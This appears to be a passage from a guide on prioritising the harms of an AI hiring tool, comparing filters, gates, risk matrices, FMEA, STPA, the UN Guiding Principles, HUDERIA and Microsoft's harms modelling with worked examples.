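Intended use, unsupported use and deliberate misuse need different mitigations. Better scoring of candidates makes the intended use fairer, and clear instructions or a technical limit may prevent unsupported use. None of these would stop a recruiter who wants to discriminate, so the company might also need access logs and someone to review them.

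Farsight's labels divide uses differently. "High-stakes" refers to fields such as medicine, finance and law, so a use such as hiring can be both intended and high-stakes. The tool gives each use only one label, so a team that borrows the scheme should record the stakes separately.

The team moves entry 12 to a misuse list, which needs its own owner and a review date before release. They still have to score the entry there, because the EU AI Act's risk process covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

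### Removing what existing controls cover

Some harms may already have a mitigation in place. For example, a company that lets every rejected applicant ask for a human review may not need to plan that measure again for each new product.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, includes a filter of this kind. It applies to a new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. This exemption can lapse if, for instance, OpenAI starts letting customers retrain a model, because the old report may no longer apply.

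A control can also have gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was monitoring its models during development, but had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring.

Before setting an entry aside, a team should be able to name the control, point to a test of it and confirm that it covers the new system. In the example, the company restricts access to its applicant database, but the screening tool stores its own copies of CVs elsewhere, so entry 4, the data leak, stays on the list. This filter removes nothing from the example, leaving seven entries to score (the merged entry 1 and entries 4 to 9).

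Of the five filters, this one comes closest to scoring, because a team that calls a harm "covered" has judged its residual risk acceptable. If the team can't agree on that, it should keep the harm on the list and score it.

### Filters that work as gates

A gate is a filter with several tests, and it removes any entry that fails one of them, however well the entry does on the others. In scoring, by contrast, a very high severity can make up for a low likelihood.

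OpenAI uses a gate to decide which of its models' capabilities to track most closely. The risk that a capability creates must be:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage;
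- net new, meaning that nobody could achieve the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible remedy can prevent it once the event has happened.

Three areas pass: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs when it crosses them. These criteria come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, still covers these three areas.

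Passing this gate can lead to stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold for the first time and would need them.

Legal categories can also help narrow the list. ExploreGen sorted its 138 uses of facial recognition into the EU AI Act's risk classes, with 10 prohibited, 66 high risk and 62 limited or low risk. A company could rule out the prohibited uses, examine the high-risk ones closely and review the rest more briefly.

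Herdel and colleagues had three compliance specialists check each of the model's classifications. The model's label matched the majority view in 94.5% of cases, but the specialists saw the label and the reasoning behind it before answering, and may have just accepted it. They agreed only moderately with one another (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). For software that identifies suspects in recorded video, the model's label was high risk, while two specialists chose prohibited and the third chose limited or low risk. At least one of these answers would wrongly keep the software on the list or wrongly remove it.

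Legal classes help a company choose which uses to examine, but the team in the example can't use them to choose among its harms, because all seven entries fall within the same high-risk use, screening job applications.

### What gates lose

Wrongful rejections accumulate when a harm must pass every test to stay on the list. Suppose there are five tests, and each wrongly rejects one in ten of the harms that should pass. If the errors are independent, only 59% of those harms will pass all five.

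Some tests are also biased against diffuse harms. Small shifts in opinion across millions of conversations, for example, could matter a great deal even if no single conversation causes severe or immediate harm. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion until version 2 left it out. The company said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its problems needed solutions at the level of society. It now handles persuasion through its usage policies and its investigations of influence operations, which may be better places for it.

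Requiring a harm to be measurable removes entries for a reason unrelated to their severity. OpenAI no longer tracks nuclear and radiological capabilities as closely as its three main areas, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. Abercrombie and colleagues note more broadly that indirect and intangible harms are often difficult to quantify.

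In its framework, OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to a second list, for areas that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI says it will study these areas, try to develop better tests and periodically review whether to change their status. Any team that uses a gate should keep a similar list for harms that fail only because the team cannot measure them yet.

The team in the example would need different criteria. None of its twelve entries comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes but useless for a hiring tool. Even with a lower threshold for severity, entry 5 would probably fail the criteria, because recruiters may stop reading applications so gradually that nobody can say when the harm began.

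Filtering the list by legal class can miss harms in uses that the law treats lightly. For example, ExploreGen classified the use of facial recognition to check patients' identities as low risk, but one compliance specialist objected that such a service could exclude people from marginalised communities.

Harms lost through merging are harder to notice, because nobody decides to reject them. Suppose forty entries describe the screening tool underrating good applicants, and one describes it marking people down for the months they spent in cancer treatment. A merged entry about underrated applicants would be accurate, but the team might never check how the tool handles gaps in employment. A team could read its smallest clusters before merging them into larger ones, because Nahar and colleagues' software found its unusual stories there.

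### Keeping a record of what was removed

A team can correct these mistakes later if it keeps a record of every entry it merged, moved or set aside. In an invented story about Farsight, Wang and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the problem of keeping no record. A teacher building a tool to give feedback on essays deletes Farsight's suggestion that teachers could lose their jobs to the tool, because she thinks it irrelevant. She then exports the tree to discuss with her colleagues, who may never learn that Farsight had suggested this harm.

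The record needs only one line per entry. For the screening tool, it would look like this:

| Entry | Decision | Reason | Look again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Qualified people from one group get fewer interviews | Merged into entry 1 | Same applicants, same harm | Scores become fairer but the gap in interviews remains |
| 3. The scoring is biased against good candidates from one group | Merged into entry 1 | It describes the cause of the same harm | Tests show that the scoring disadvantages another group |
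| 10. Job hunting is stressful | Set aside | The stress existed before the tool | Applicants complain about the tool itself |
| 11. Unemployment in the region is high | Set aside | The tool does not change the number of jobs | Many local employers adopt the tool and it rejects the same people everywhere |
| 12. A recruiter uses the tool to exclude union members | Moved to the misuse list | The harm is deliberate | The misuse review is due, before release |

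Someone other than the person who made the cuts should review the record, preferably someone who knows the people the harms would affect. If the record has only five lines, the reviewer can read all of it. If the team removed 700 entries, the reviewer could start with a random sample of 50 of them. Finding five that should have stayed would suggest that the team wrongly removed about 70. The true number could easily be half or twice that, but either would be a reason to recheck the filters.

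## Scoring harms by likelihood and severity

The filters left the team in the example with seven harms to score, plus one on the misuse list. Almost every scoring method starts with estimates of likelihood and severity. The methods differ in how they combine these estimates, and some rank harms in an order that contradicts the team's own estimates.

### Expected harm

The expected harm of a risk is its likelihood multiplied by its severity. If a team can measure both in real units, the result is the average harm over a stated period. The expected harm from misread CVs is about fifty lost interviews a year. For the data leak, suppose the company stores 100,000 applications and has a one-in-fifty chance each year of a leak that exposes them all. The expected harm is then 2,000 exposed applications a year.

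To rank the two harms, the team must decide how many exposures are as bad as one lost interview. If the answer is forty, the harms are equal. A higher number puts misread CVs first, and a lower one puts the leak first. The team has to judge this number because no data will supply it. Teams that score harms with levels or colours make the same judgement, often without noticing.

An average can also mislead, because in most years nothing leaks and in a bad year 100,000 people lose their privacy at once. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a description of risk should include how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as how likely it is. Wall gives the example of two planners who read the same forecast of earthquake costs over twenty years. The risk is significant to the planner who counts any cost above 20 units as a loss, but not to the one who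 counts only costs above 28.

### From expected harm to a risk matrix

Before release, a team rarely has such figures for more than one or two harms. It can instead use a risk matrix, a grid with rough levels of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a priority. The most common size is five by five, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' summary of a 2013 paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. Green cells usually mean that a risk is acceptable, yellow cells that the organisation should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and red cells that the organisation must act.

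The levels often stand for ranges that grow quickly. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, took the UK's National Risk Register as their model. Each of its likelihood levels is about five times the one before:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Under 0.2% | 0.2–1% | 1–5% | 5–25% | Over 25% |
| Relative size | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |

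Suppose severity also rises fivefold at each level. A moderate harm, at level 3 for both likelihood and severity, has an expected harm of 25 × 25 = 625. A frequent but mild harm, at level 5 for likelihood and level 1 for severity, has an expected harm of 625 × 1 = 625. Many teams multiply the level numbers instead, which gives 9 for the moderate harm and 5 for the frequent one, although their expected harms are equal.

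Multiplying level numbers can also put harms in the wrong order. A harm at level 2 for likelihood and level 3 for severity has an expected harm of 125, a fifth of the frequent harm's. But it scores 2 × 3 = 6, so it would rank above the frequent harm, which scores 5.

Adding the level numbers puts these harms in the right order, with 6 for the moderate harm, 6 for the frequent one and 5 for the last. This works because each level is five times the one below it, so the sum counts the multiplications by five. These three harms are a counterexample to Talbot's (2017) claim, in *What's right with risk matrices?*, that adding and multiplying would set the same priorities. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the car industry's hazard analysis adds its ranks. But adding is correct only if every step on both scales is the same multiple, and a team has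 no obvious way to check that a severity of 4 is five times as bad as a 3.

Severity levels are normally an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not the distance between levels. Krisper points out that multiplying them has no defined meaning, because the numbers are only labels for words such as "moderate" and "high". For AI harms, the order may be all that people can agree on. *AI Harmonics* (2025) gives the example of raters who agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but disagree about how large each gap is. This is an equally good reason to ask people to choose levels and to avoid doing arithmetic with their answers.

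### How a matrix puts harms in the wrong order

Cox's (2008) mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that harms in the same cell are tied even if they differ enormously, so without further information users can only choose between them at random. SPE describes a matrix whose top severity level starts at losses of $20 million. A $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo oil well blowout, would get the same severity score as a $20 million loss.

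A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In a two-by-two grid, for example, likelihood and severity might each run from 0 to 1 and be split into low and high at 0.5. Harms that are low on both have low priority, harms that are high on one have medium priority, and harms that are high on both have high priority.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Priority on the grid | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
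| Moderate harm | 0.45 | 0.45 | Low | 0.20 |
| Trivial harm | 0.51 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.03 |

The trivial harm gets the higher priority because its likelihood is just above the dividing line, although its expected harm is about an eighth that of the moderate harm.

More cells make such errors smaller but can't remove them all. On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected harm form a curve that slopes downwards, because a rarer harm must be more severe to match a more common one. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so they never follow the curve. A designer may still want every red risk to be larger than every green one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proofs, shows that red and green cells then can't share an edge, so the grid needs a third colour.

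Two further conditions leave only one possible colouring of a three-by-three grid. The top right cell is red, every cell in the lowest row or column is green, and the other three are yellow. A harm at the lowest level of likelihood is therefore green even at the highest level of severity. A team that finds this unacceptable wants something other than a ranking by expected harm. Many designers don't follow the rules. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers that recommended risk matrices, and most had coloured their grids inconsistently.

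Cox's most serious result concerns lists where severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose the likelihood and severity of every harm on the two-by-two grid add up to 0.75. Medium-priority harms then have an expected harm below 0.125, while low-priority harms have an expected harm of at least 0.125. The grid therefore ranks every pair of harms from the two groups in the wrong order, and a team would do better by choosing at random. Such lists are common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

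In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the problem in real data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still separated low risks from medium ones correctly. Epstein-Barr virus, a medium risk, had a calculated risk of 90, while the low risks ranged from 0.003 to 3. To produce a reversal, the researchers had to invent data points that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. However, they studied only one case, and the severity values were their own judgements, in powers of ten.

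Scores also depend on how a team defines an event. Krisper cites Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak would rank higher because each spill is worse. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. The same problem arises when software makes a small error thousands of times. The team in the example could rate a misread CV as minor because it affects one person, without counting the other forty-nine.

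Even the direction of the numbering can change the ranking. In most of the 30 papers, higher numbers meant worse risks, but in five, lower numbers did. If 1 means the most likely or most severe on the five-level scale, the moderate harm still scores 3 × 3 = 9, but the frequent harm now scores 1 × 5 = 5. Because the lowest score now has priority, the frequent harm moves from second place to first. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which reversing the scale swapped the order of "severe losses" and preventing a blowout. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that small changes to the boundaries between levels could also reorder the risks.

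### How well people read a matrix

Cox criticises the grid itself. Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the UK public to test whether people understand the grid. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more in likelihood.

The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared three grids and a short paragraph of text. Participants averaged 7.60 with a standard grid, 7.20 with a square-celled grid, 7.75 with a "logarithmic" grid whose cells get larger towards the top right, and 7.21 with the text. Only the logarithmic grid produced significantly higher scores than the text, by about half a question.

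The second experiment, with 1,273 people, dropped the square cells and varied two more features. The labels on the levels were either linear (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) or geometric (1, 5, 25, 125, 625), and the explanation of each level was either in a separate legend or part of the grid or text. Everyone learned that each level was five times the one before. The average scores out of 18 were:

| Labels | Explanation | Standard grid | Logarithmic grid | Text |
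|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Legend | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Integrated | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Legend | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Integrated | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Geometric labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, far more than any change to the grid's shape did. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read almost directly from these labels, but a large improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out. The labels also helped people who saw no grid. With a legend, people who read the paragraph of text scored at least as well as those who saw either grid. People with geometric labels did slightly worse on the easiest questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar.

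Even the best combination left people wrong on more than a third of the comparisons. Most participants had little experience of risk matrices, and none had to place a risk on the grid or rank a long list, so professionals might do better or worse. Still, changing the labels takes a team almost no effort. The new labels also correct the arithmetic if severity really does rise fivefold with each level, because 25 × 25 equals 625 × 1. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such specific numbers could make a rough estimate look precise.

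In the leaflet *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people favoured changes that moved a risk into a different-coloured cell of a risk matrix, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. A team could likewise choose a small improvement that turns a red harm yellow over a bigger one that leaves another harm red. They recommend avoiding colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

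### The case for using a matrix anyway

Defenders of the matrix mostly accept the mathematics but value the tool for other reasons. One advantage listed in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* is that a matrix draws senior managers' attention to the main risks without swamping them with less important ones. Talbot, who helped build a software product for risk assessment, argues that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. On this view, whether a risk comes third or fourth in the top ten hardly matters if all ten get attention.

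Talbot illustrates this with an imaginary workshop about staff slipping on water in a kitchen. The group first calls an injury unlikely. It then checks past incident reports, finds more than seven cases in ten years and raises the rating. The group might not have checked the reports if nobody had asked it to choose a rating.

This defence depends on people explaining their choices. Cox recommends using matrices only with caution and with "careful explanations of embedded judgments", and Talbot asks for a precise statement of each risk and clear definitions of each level. Vatanpour and colleagues would use the matrix to start a discussion, but not to make the decision. For the screening tool, writing "severity 5 because the CVs include home addresses and health details, likelihood 2 because an outside tester failed to get in" gives a colleague two claims to check, which the scores alone would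 not.

No one knows whether such discussions lead to better decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk management. The case for matrices is based on professional experience. Mathematical proofs show that matrices can produce errors, but not how often those errors affect real teams.

Krisper would abandon the matrix and estimate real quantities as ranges. The team might estimate that between 20 and 120 applicants will miss an interview each year because their CVs were misread. Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of random values from the ranges for each harm and shows how the totals vary. If the results for two harms overlap heavily, the team can't yet rank them. The method suits misread CVs, which the team can count in a trial. It is much harder to put a believable range on what happens when recruiters gradually stop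 reading applications.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and scores each one. It adds a third estimate to likelihood and severity: how hard the failure is to detect. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide it into seven steps, which the team could apply to entry 8 like this:

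1. List what the system has to do. The tool has to read each applicant's work history.
2. Identify how that can go wrong. The tool drops jobs from older CV formats.
3. Identify the effect and score its severity. An experienced applicant loses an interview, for a score of 7.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it occurs. The developers tested only recent formats, for a score of 6.
5. Identify the controls and score detection. Recruiters see the extracted text and rarely open the original, for a score of 7.
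6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, or RPN. Here it is 7 × 6 × 7 = 294.
7. Plan actions, starting with the highest RPN.

Each score runs from 1 to 10. The team scores detection by difficulty, as *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) does, so a problem that is easy to notice gets a low number. The scores for the main list are:

| Harm | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
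|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualified applicants from one group lose interviews | 8 | Not measured | 8 | Blank |
| 4. Applicants' personal data leaks | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| 5. Recruiters stop reading applications | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| 6. Rejection messages confuse applicants | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| 7. Applicants who use screen readers cannot complete the form | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| 8. The tool misreads older CV formats | 7 | 6 | 7 | 294 |
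| 9. Recruiters take the blame for the tool's errors | 5 | 3 | 6 | 90 |

On the separate misuse list, the recruiter who excludes union members scores 9 × 2 × 9 = 162.

Entry 1 has no RPN because the team hasn't tested whether the tool treats groups differently. Depending on the missing score, its RPN could be anything from 64 to 640, ranking it anywhere from fifth to first. Running that test would improve the ranking more than further debate about the other six entries.

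The data leak ranks last of the six harms with an RPN, below confusing rejection messages, even though the team gave it the highest severity score. This is partly because it scored low for detection, meaning that it is easy to detect. In a factory, easy detection prevents harm because an inspector who spots a faulty part can stop it from leaving the building. A company that quickly spots a leak can warn applicants, but their data has already leaked. Krisper also objects that easy detection can greatly reduce an RPN without reducing the hazard.

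Teams also need to check which way the detection scale runs. Rismani and colleagues' version of step 5 scores how likely detection is, so a harm that is easy to detect gets a high number. If the team reversed its scale to match, the leak would score 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 and the confusing messages 4 × 5 × 8 = 160. The leak would now rank higher only because it is easier to notice, which is a bad reason to prioritise a harm.

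Multiplying three ordinal scores causes further problems. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) summarises criticisms by Bowles, an engineering researcher. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different risk priority numbers (RPNs), and 24 of them produce an RPN of exactly 60. RPNs are also unevenly spaced. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. The effect of a one-point change in one score depends on the other two. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give an RPN of 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

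Some people who know about these problems still multiply the scores. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, notes that its scales for occurrence and detection are highly non-linear, but keeps the usual formula for consistency and convenience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer that uses a similar formula, multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability" to score hazards from 1 to 64. The reviewers gave the developer 0% on how precisely it defined its method, because it was unclear how it arrived at the individual scores.

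A team can keep FMEA's worksheet but put severity first, to stop a mild harm from outranking a grave one. One rule is to act on any harm with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Another is to sort by severity, and use occurrence and then detection only to break ties. Either rule would move the data leak to the top. Sorting needs no multiplication and uses only the order of the scores, so it works with ordinal scales. The drawback is that one extra point of severity outweighs any difference in likelihood, so the ranking depends heavily on the severity scores. Healthcare FMEA, a version from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, instead has users score detection only after a decision tree has shown that a failure needs further action.

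### Testing FMEA in a hospital

Shebl and colleagues tested whether FMEA's results are accurate. In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in the same English health service trust each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then checked the teams' work in four ways.

To check face validity (whether the results look right to an informed observer), a researcher spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards and two days in the laboratories. Both teams had mapped the main steps correctly.

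To check content validity, the researchers asked 56 colleagues, all health professionals who had not joined the teams, whether they thought the analysis was complete. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One had no comments on the results but questioned the evidence for the scoring scales. Another said the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies, and disagreed with some of the priorities. The third was satisfied. Three replies are too few to show how complete the analysis was.

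A test of criterion validity compares results with an independent measure, in this case the trust's database of reported incidents. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. The teams' scores also matched the records poorly. The teams expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while the people reporting similar incidents expected them about once a year. Most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7 out of 10, but every matching incident had caused minor harm or none.

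The database is a poor standard for judging frequency. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patient records, so the teams' higher estimates may have been more accurate than the database's figures. Under-reporting doesn't explain why the teams overlooked the missing doses, because those incidents were in the database.

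Finally, the researchers examined construct validity, which here meant whether the RPN makes sense as a measure of priority. They judged that it does not, because it multiplies ordinal scores.

Shebl and colleagues recommend bringing people from different professions together to map a process and discuss what could go wrong, but they doubt that teams need to score the possible failures. They warn that people may start working to lower the risk priority number (RPN) instead of protecting patients, and they advise hospitals not to set priorities by failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) alone. A team assessing an AI system could apply this advice by checking its list of harms against complaints and incident reports before debating scores. For a new product, it would have to use records from similar tools.

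### What machine-learning practitioners thought of FMEA and STPA

Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners from six companies whether FMEA could work for social and ethical risks. They also asked about system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer safety method that looks for unsafe interactions between people and technology, even when no part has failed. STPA has four steps, and for the screening tool they might go as follows:

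1. Identify the losses to prevent and the people affected. Qualified applicants lose interviews.
2. Draw who or what controls the system, and what feedback they receive. Recruiters can overrule the tool, but they see only its shortlist.
3. Find control actions that would be unsafe if someone took them wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. Recruiters don't overrule a wrongful rejection.
4. Work out how that could happen. Recruiters never see rejected applications, so they have no reason to doubt the scores.

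STPA describes entry 5 better than FMEA does, because the danger comes from how recruiters and the tool work together. It also suggests a remedy, which is to show recruiters a sample of rejected applications. But STPA doesn't score likelihood or severity, so the team would still need another way to rank its findings.

The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure, which their existing practice often lacked. They had no clear guidelines on which mitigations were required and which could wait, so the choice depended on available resources and the product team's priorities. Many liked FMEA's ordered steps. They had little trouble thinking of failures, such as a chatbot responding worse to people from poorer postcodes, but were less sure they could find them all.

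Scoring the harms was harder. One research scientist said that some concerns are serious, but "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A score from 1 to 10 would hide that uncertainty unless the team could leave it blank or give a range. Participants also wanted guidance on whether to assess an effect by the interests of the company, the people directly affected, or society. That choice can change the severity score.

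Participants noted that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, so anyone using it would need to know the social setting well. They preferred STPA in this respect because it starts from the people affected and what they value, although an ethicist warned that its diagrams would inevitably simplify social life. Both methods seemed difficult to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single use to analyse. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method is a way to decide whether a technology should exist. In their example, FMEA or STPA could make software that classifies people by gender only marginally safer, and would not address the objection to automating that task.

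The participants' views were first impressions. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it for about ten. None of the participants was a safety engineering expert, and the study did not test whether either method would improve their priorities. Many doubted that their companies would adopt the methods. One product manager said they were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. STPA seemed to need the most training, and participants wanted concrete evidence that it worked before exploring it further.

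## Ranking by severity first

A new AI system has no record of failures from which to estimate likelihood, but a team can often judge severity by thinking through what would happen to the person affected. The research scientist who couldn't tell whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely might still have been able to say how bad it would be. Entry 1 in the example still has no likelihood score, but its severity score is 8 out of 10, so a team ranking by severity can already place it.

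There is also a moral reason to put severity first. Ranking by expected harm places a grave harm no higher than a mild one if the grave harm is rare enough. People who take a human rights approach object that the company gains from leaving a rare danger in place, while someone else suffers if the harm occurs.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The 31 principles are not legally binding, but those on companies apply to businesses of every size. Companies should judge the severity of a harm by three factors, which the United Nations explains in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the principles:

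- scale, meaning how grave the harm is;
- scope, meaning how many people it affects or will affect;
- irremediability, meaning any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before.

One factor is enough to make a harm severe. Money counts as a remedy only if it can restore what the person lost. The company could pay an applicant whose health details leaked, but it couldn't make the details private again.

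Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe, and with those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". The United Nations gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who become harder to reinstate if they have to move away to find other work. Similarly, a recruiter who spots a wrongful rejection by the screening tool within a week can still invite the applicant to an interview, but not once someone else has the job.

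The United Nations accepts that probability may help to rank possible harms in some circumstances, but a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm lower priority. A company must also consider whether it could remedy the harm afterwards.

The risks in question are risks to people, not to the company. A team can't rank whole rights, for example by always putting privacy above equal treatment, because human rights law has no such hierarchy. It has to compare the particular harms on its list, paying attention to groups that are more vulnerable. Four of the entries in the example might look like this:

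| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can the company put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Applicants' personal data leaks | High where CVs include health details or home addresses | Up to 100,000 people | No |
| 6. Rejection messages confuse applicants | Low | Many of the rejected applicants | Yes, with a clearer message |
| 7. Applicants who use screen readers cannot complete the form | High, because they cannot apply | Every applicant who relies on a screen reader | Yes, if the vacancy is still open |
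| 8. The tool misreads older CV formats | High, because they lose an interview | About fifty people a year | Only if someone notices in time |

Scope can overlap with likelihood. Misread CVs harm fifty applicants a year, and that figure measures both, so a team that scores it under both headings counts it twice. The two are separate for the data leak, which has a one-in-fifty chance of happening and would affect 100,000 people.

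After dealing with the most severe harms, the company should move on to the next most severe, and continue until it has addressed them all. This rule is stricter than an ordinary cut-off because a low rank can justify delaying action on a harm, but not ignoring it.

### HUDERIA, step by step

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted these factors for AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance for companies and public bodies on assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four elements, which the team in the example could apply like this:

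1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the tool and the people it may affect. It looks for risk factors in the tool's purpose, its design and the way recruiters will use it. It then lists possible harms and makes a first estimate of each one's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally, it decides whether the tool needs a fuller assessment, or whether the company should build it at all.
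2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the tool. It considers what its own members' backgrounds might lead them to overlook, then chooses a way to consult the people affected. For example, it could ask applicants who use screen readers to try the form.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could happen, looks for any it missed, and estimates the same four variables in more detail.
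4. **Mitigation plan.** The team sets priorities, chooses measures and makes someone responsible for each. Where appropriate, it also gives affected people a way to seek a remedy.

The team should repeat the review when the system or its surroundings change. It may also reorder the elements or use only some of them.

The decision at the end of the first element involves answering what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions". These include whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data is good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to reduce the risks. A company that would struggle to answer them has a reason to stop before ranking anything.

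Under HUDERIA, scope also includes how long the effects last, and teams should consider what proportion of a group would suffer them. If 200 of the 50,000 applicants use screen readers and the form shuts them all out, it excludes only 0.4% of applicants but everyone in that group. Reversibility can also vary from person to person. An applicant with savings may recover from a lost interview more easily than one who is about to lose their home.

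Under HUDERIA, teams set priorities by relative probability and severity together, whereas the UN principles put severity strictly first. The Council of Europe lets teams combine the two with a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of rules. A team could therefore follow HUDERIA and still multiply ordinal scores.

A team may also skip the later elements if the harms it has found are insignificant or unlikely. The team could then drop a rare but grave harm before anyone has consulted the people it would affect. To follow the UN rule as well, the team should skip the later elements only if it has found no plausible severe harm.

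The Council of Europe suggests choosing measures in this order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people affected, and compensate them only when nothing else is possible or effective.

### Microsoft's harms modelling

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* describes a similar exercise for product teams. The team first identifies the people its product affects, including those who aren't customers. It then writes a sentence for each possible harm, following a pattern for intended use, unintended use, system error or misuse. Entry 8 would follow the system error pattern: if the CV reader didn't work properly, an experienced applicant could lose an interview.

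A template from Microsoft has columns for severity, scale, probability and frequency, and a final column that rates the harm's overall potential as low, moderate or high. Since "scale" has its own column beside severity, it presumably means how many people the harm reaches, which the UN calls scope. The methods compare as follows:

| | UN Guiding Principles | HUDERIA | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
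| How grave the harm is | Scale | Scale | Severity |
| How many people it affects | Scope | Scope | Scale |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Irremediability | Reversibility | No column |
| How likely it is | Secondary | Probability | Probability and frequency |
| How to combine the factors | Most severe first | The team chooses | Qualitative judgement |

Separating probability from frequency is useful because a single likelihood score doesn't distinguish them. Before testing, the team might think there is an even chance that the tool misreads older CVs at all, but be confident that if it does, it will misread about fifty a year.

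A bigger drawback is that the template has no column for reversibility. A leak and a confusing message could get similar ratings for the number of people affected, even though the company can correct only the message. The template also rates types of harm, such as "opportunity loss" or "privacy loss", instead of individual harms. Biased scores, misread CVs and the inaccessible form could all fall under opportunity loss, so the team couldn't use a high rating there to decide which to fix first.

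### Describing the levels of severity

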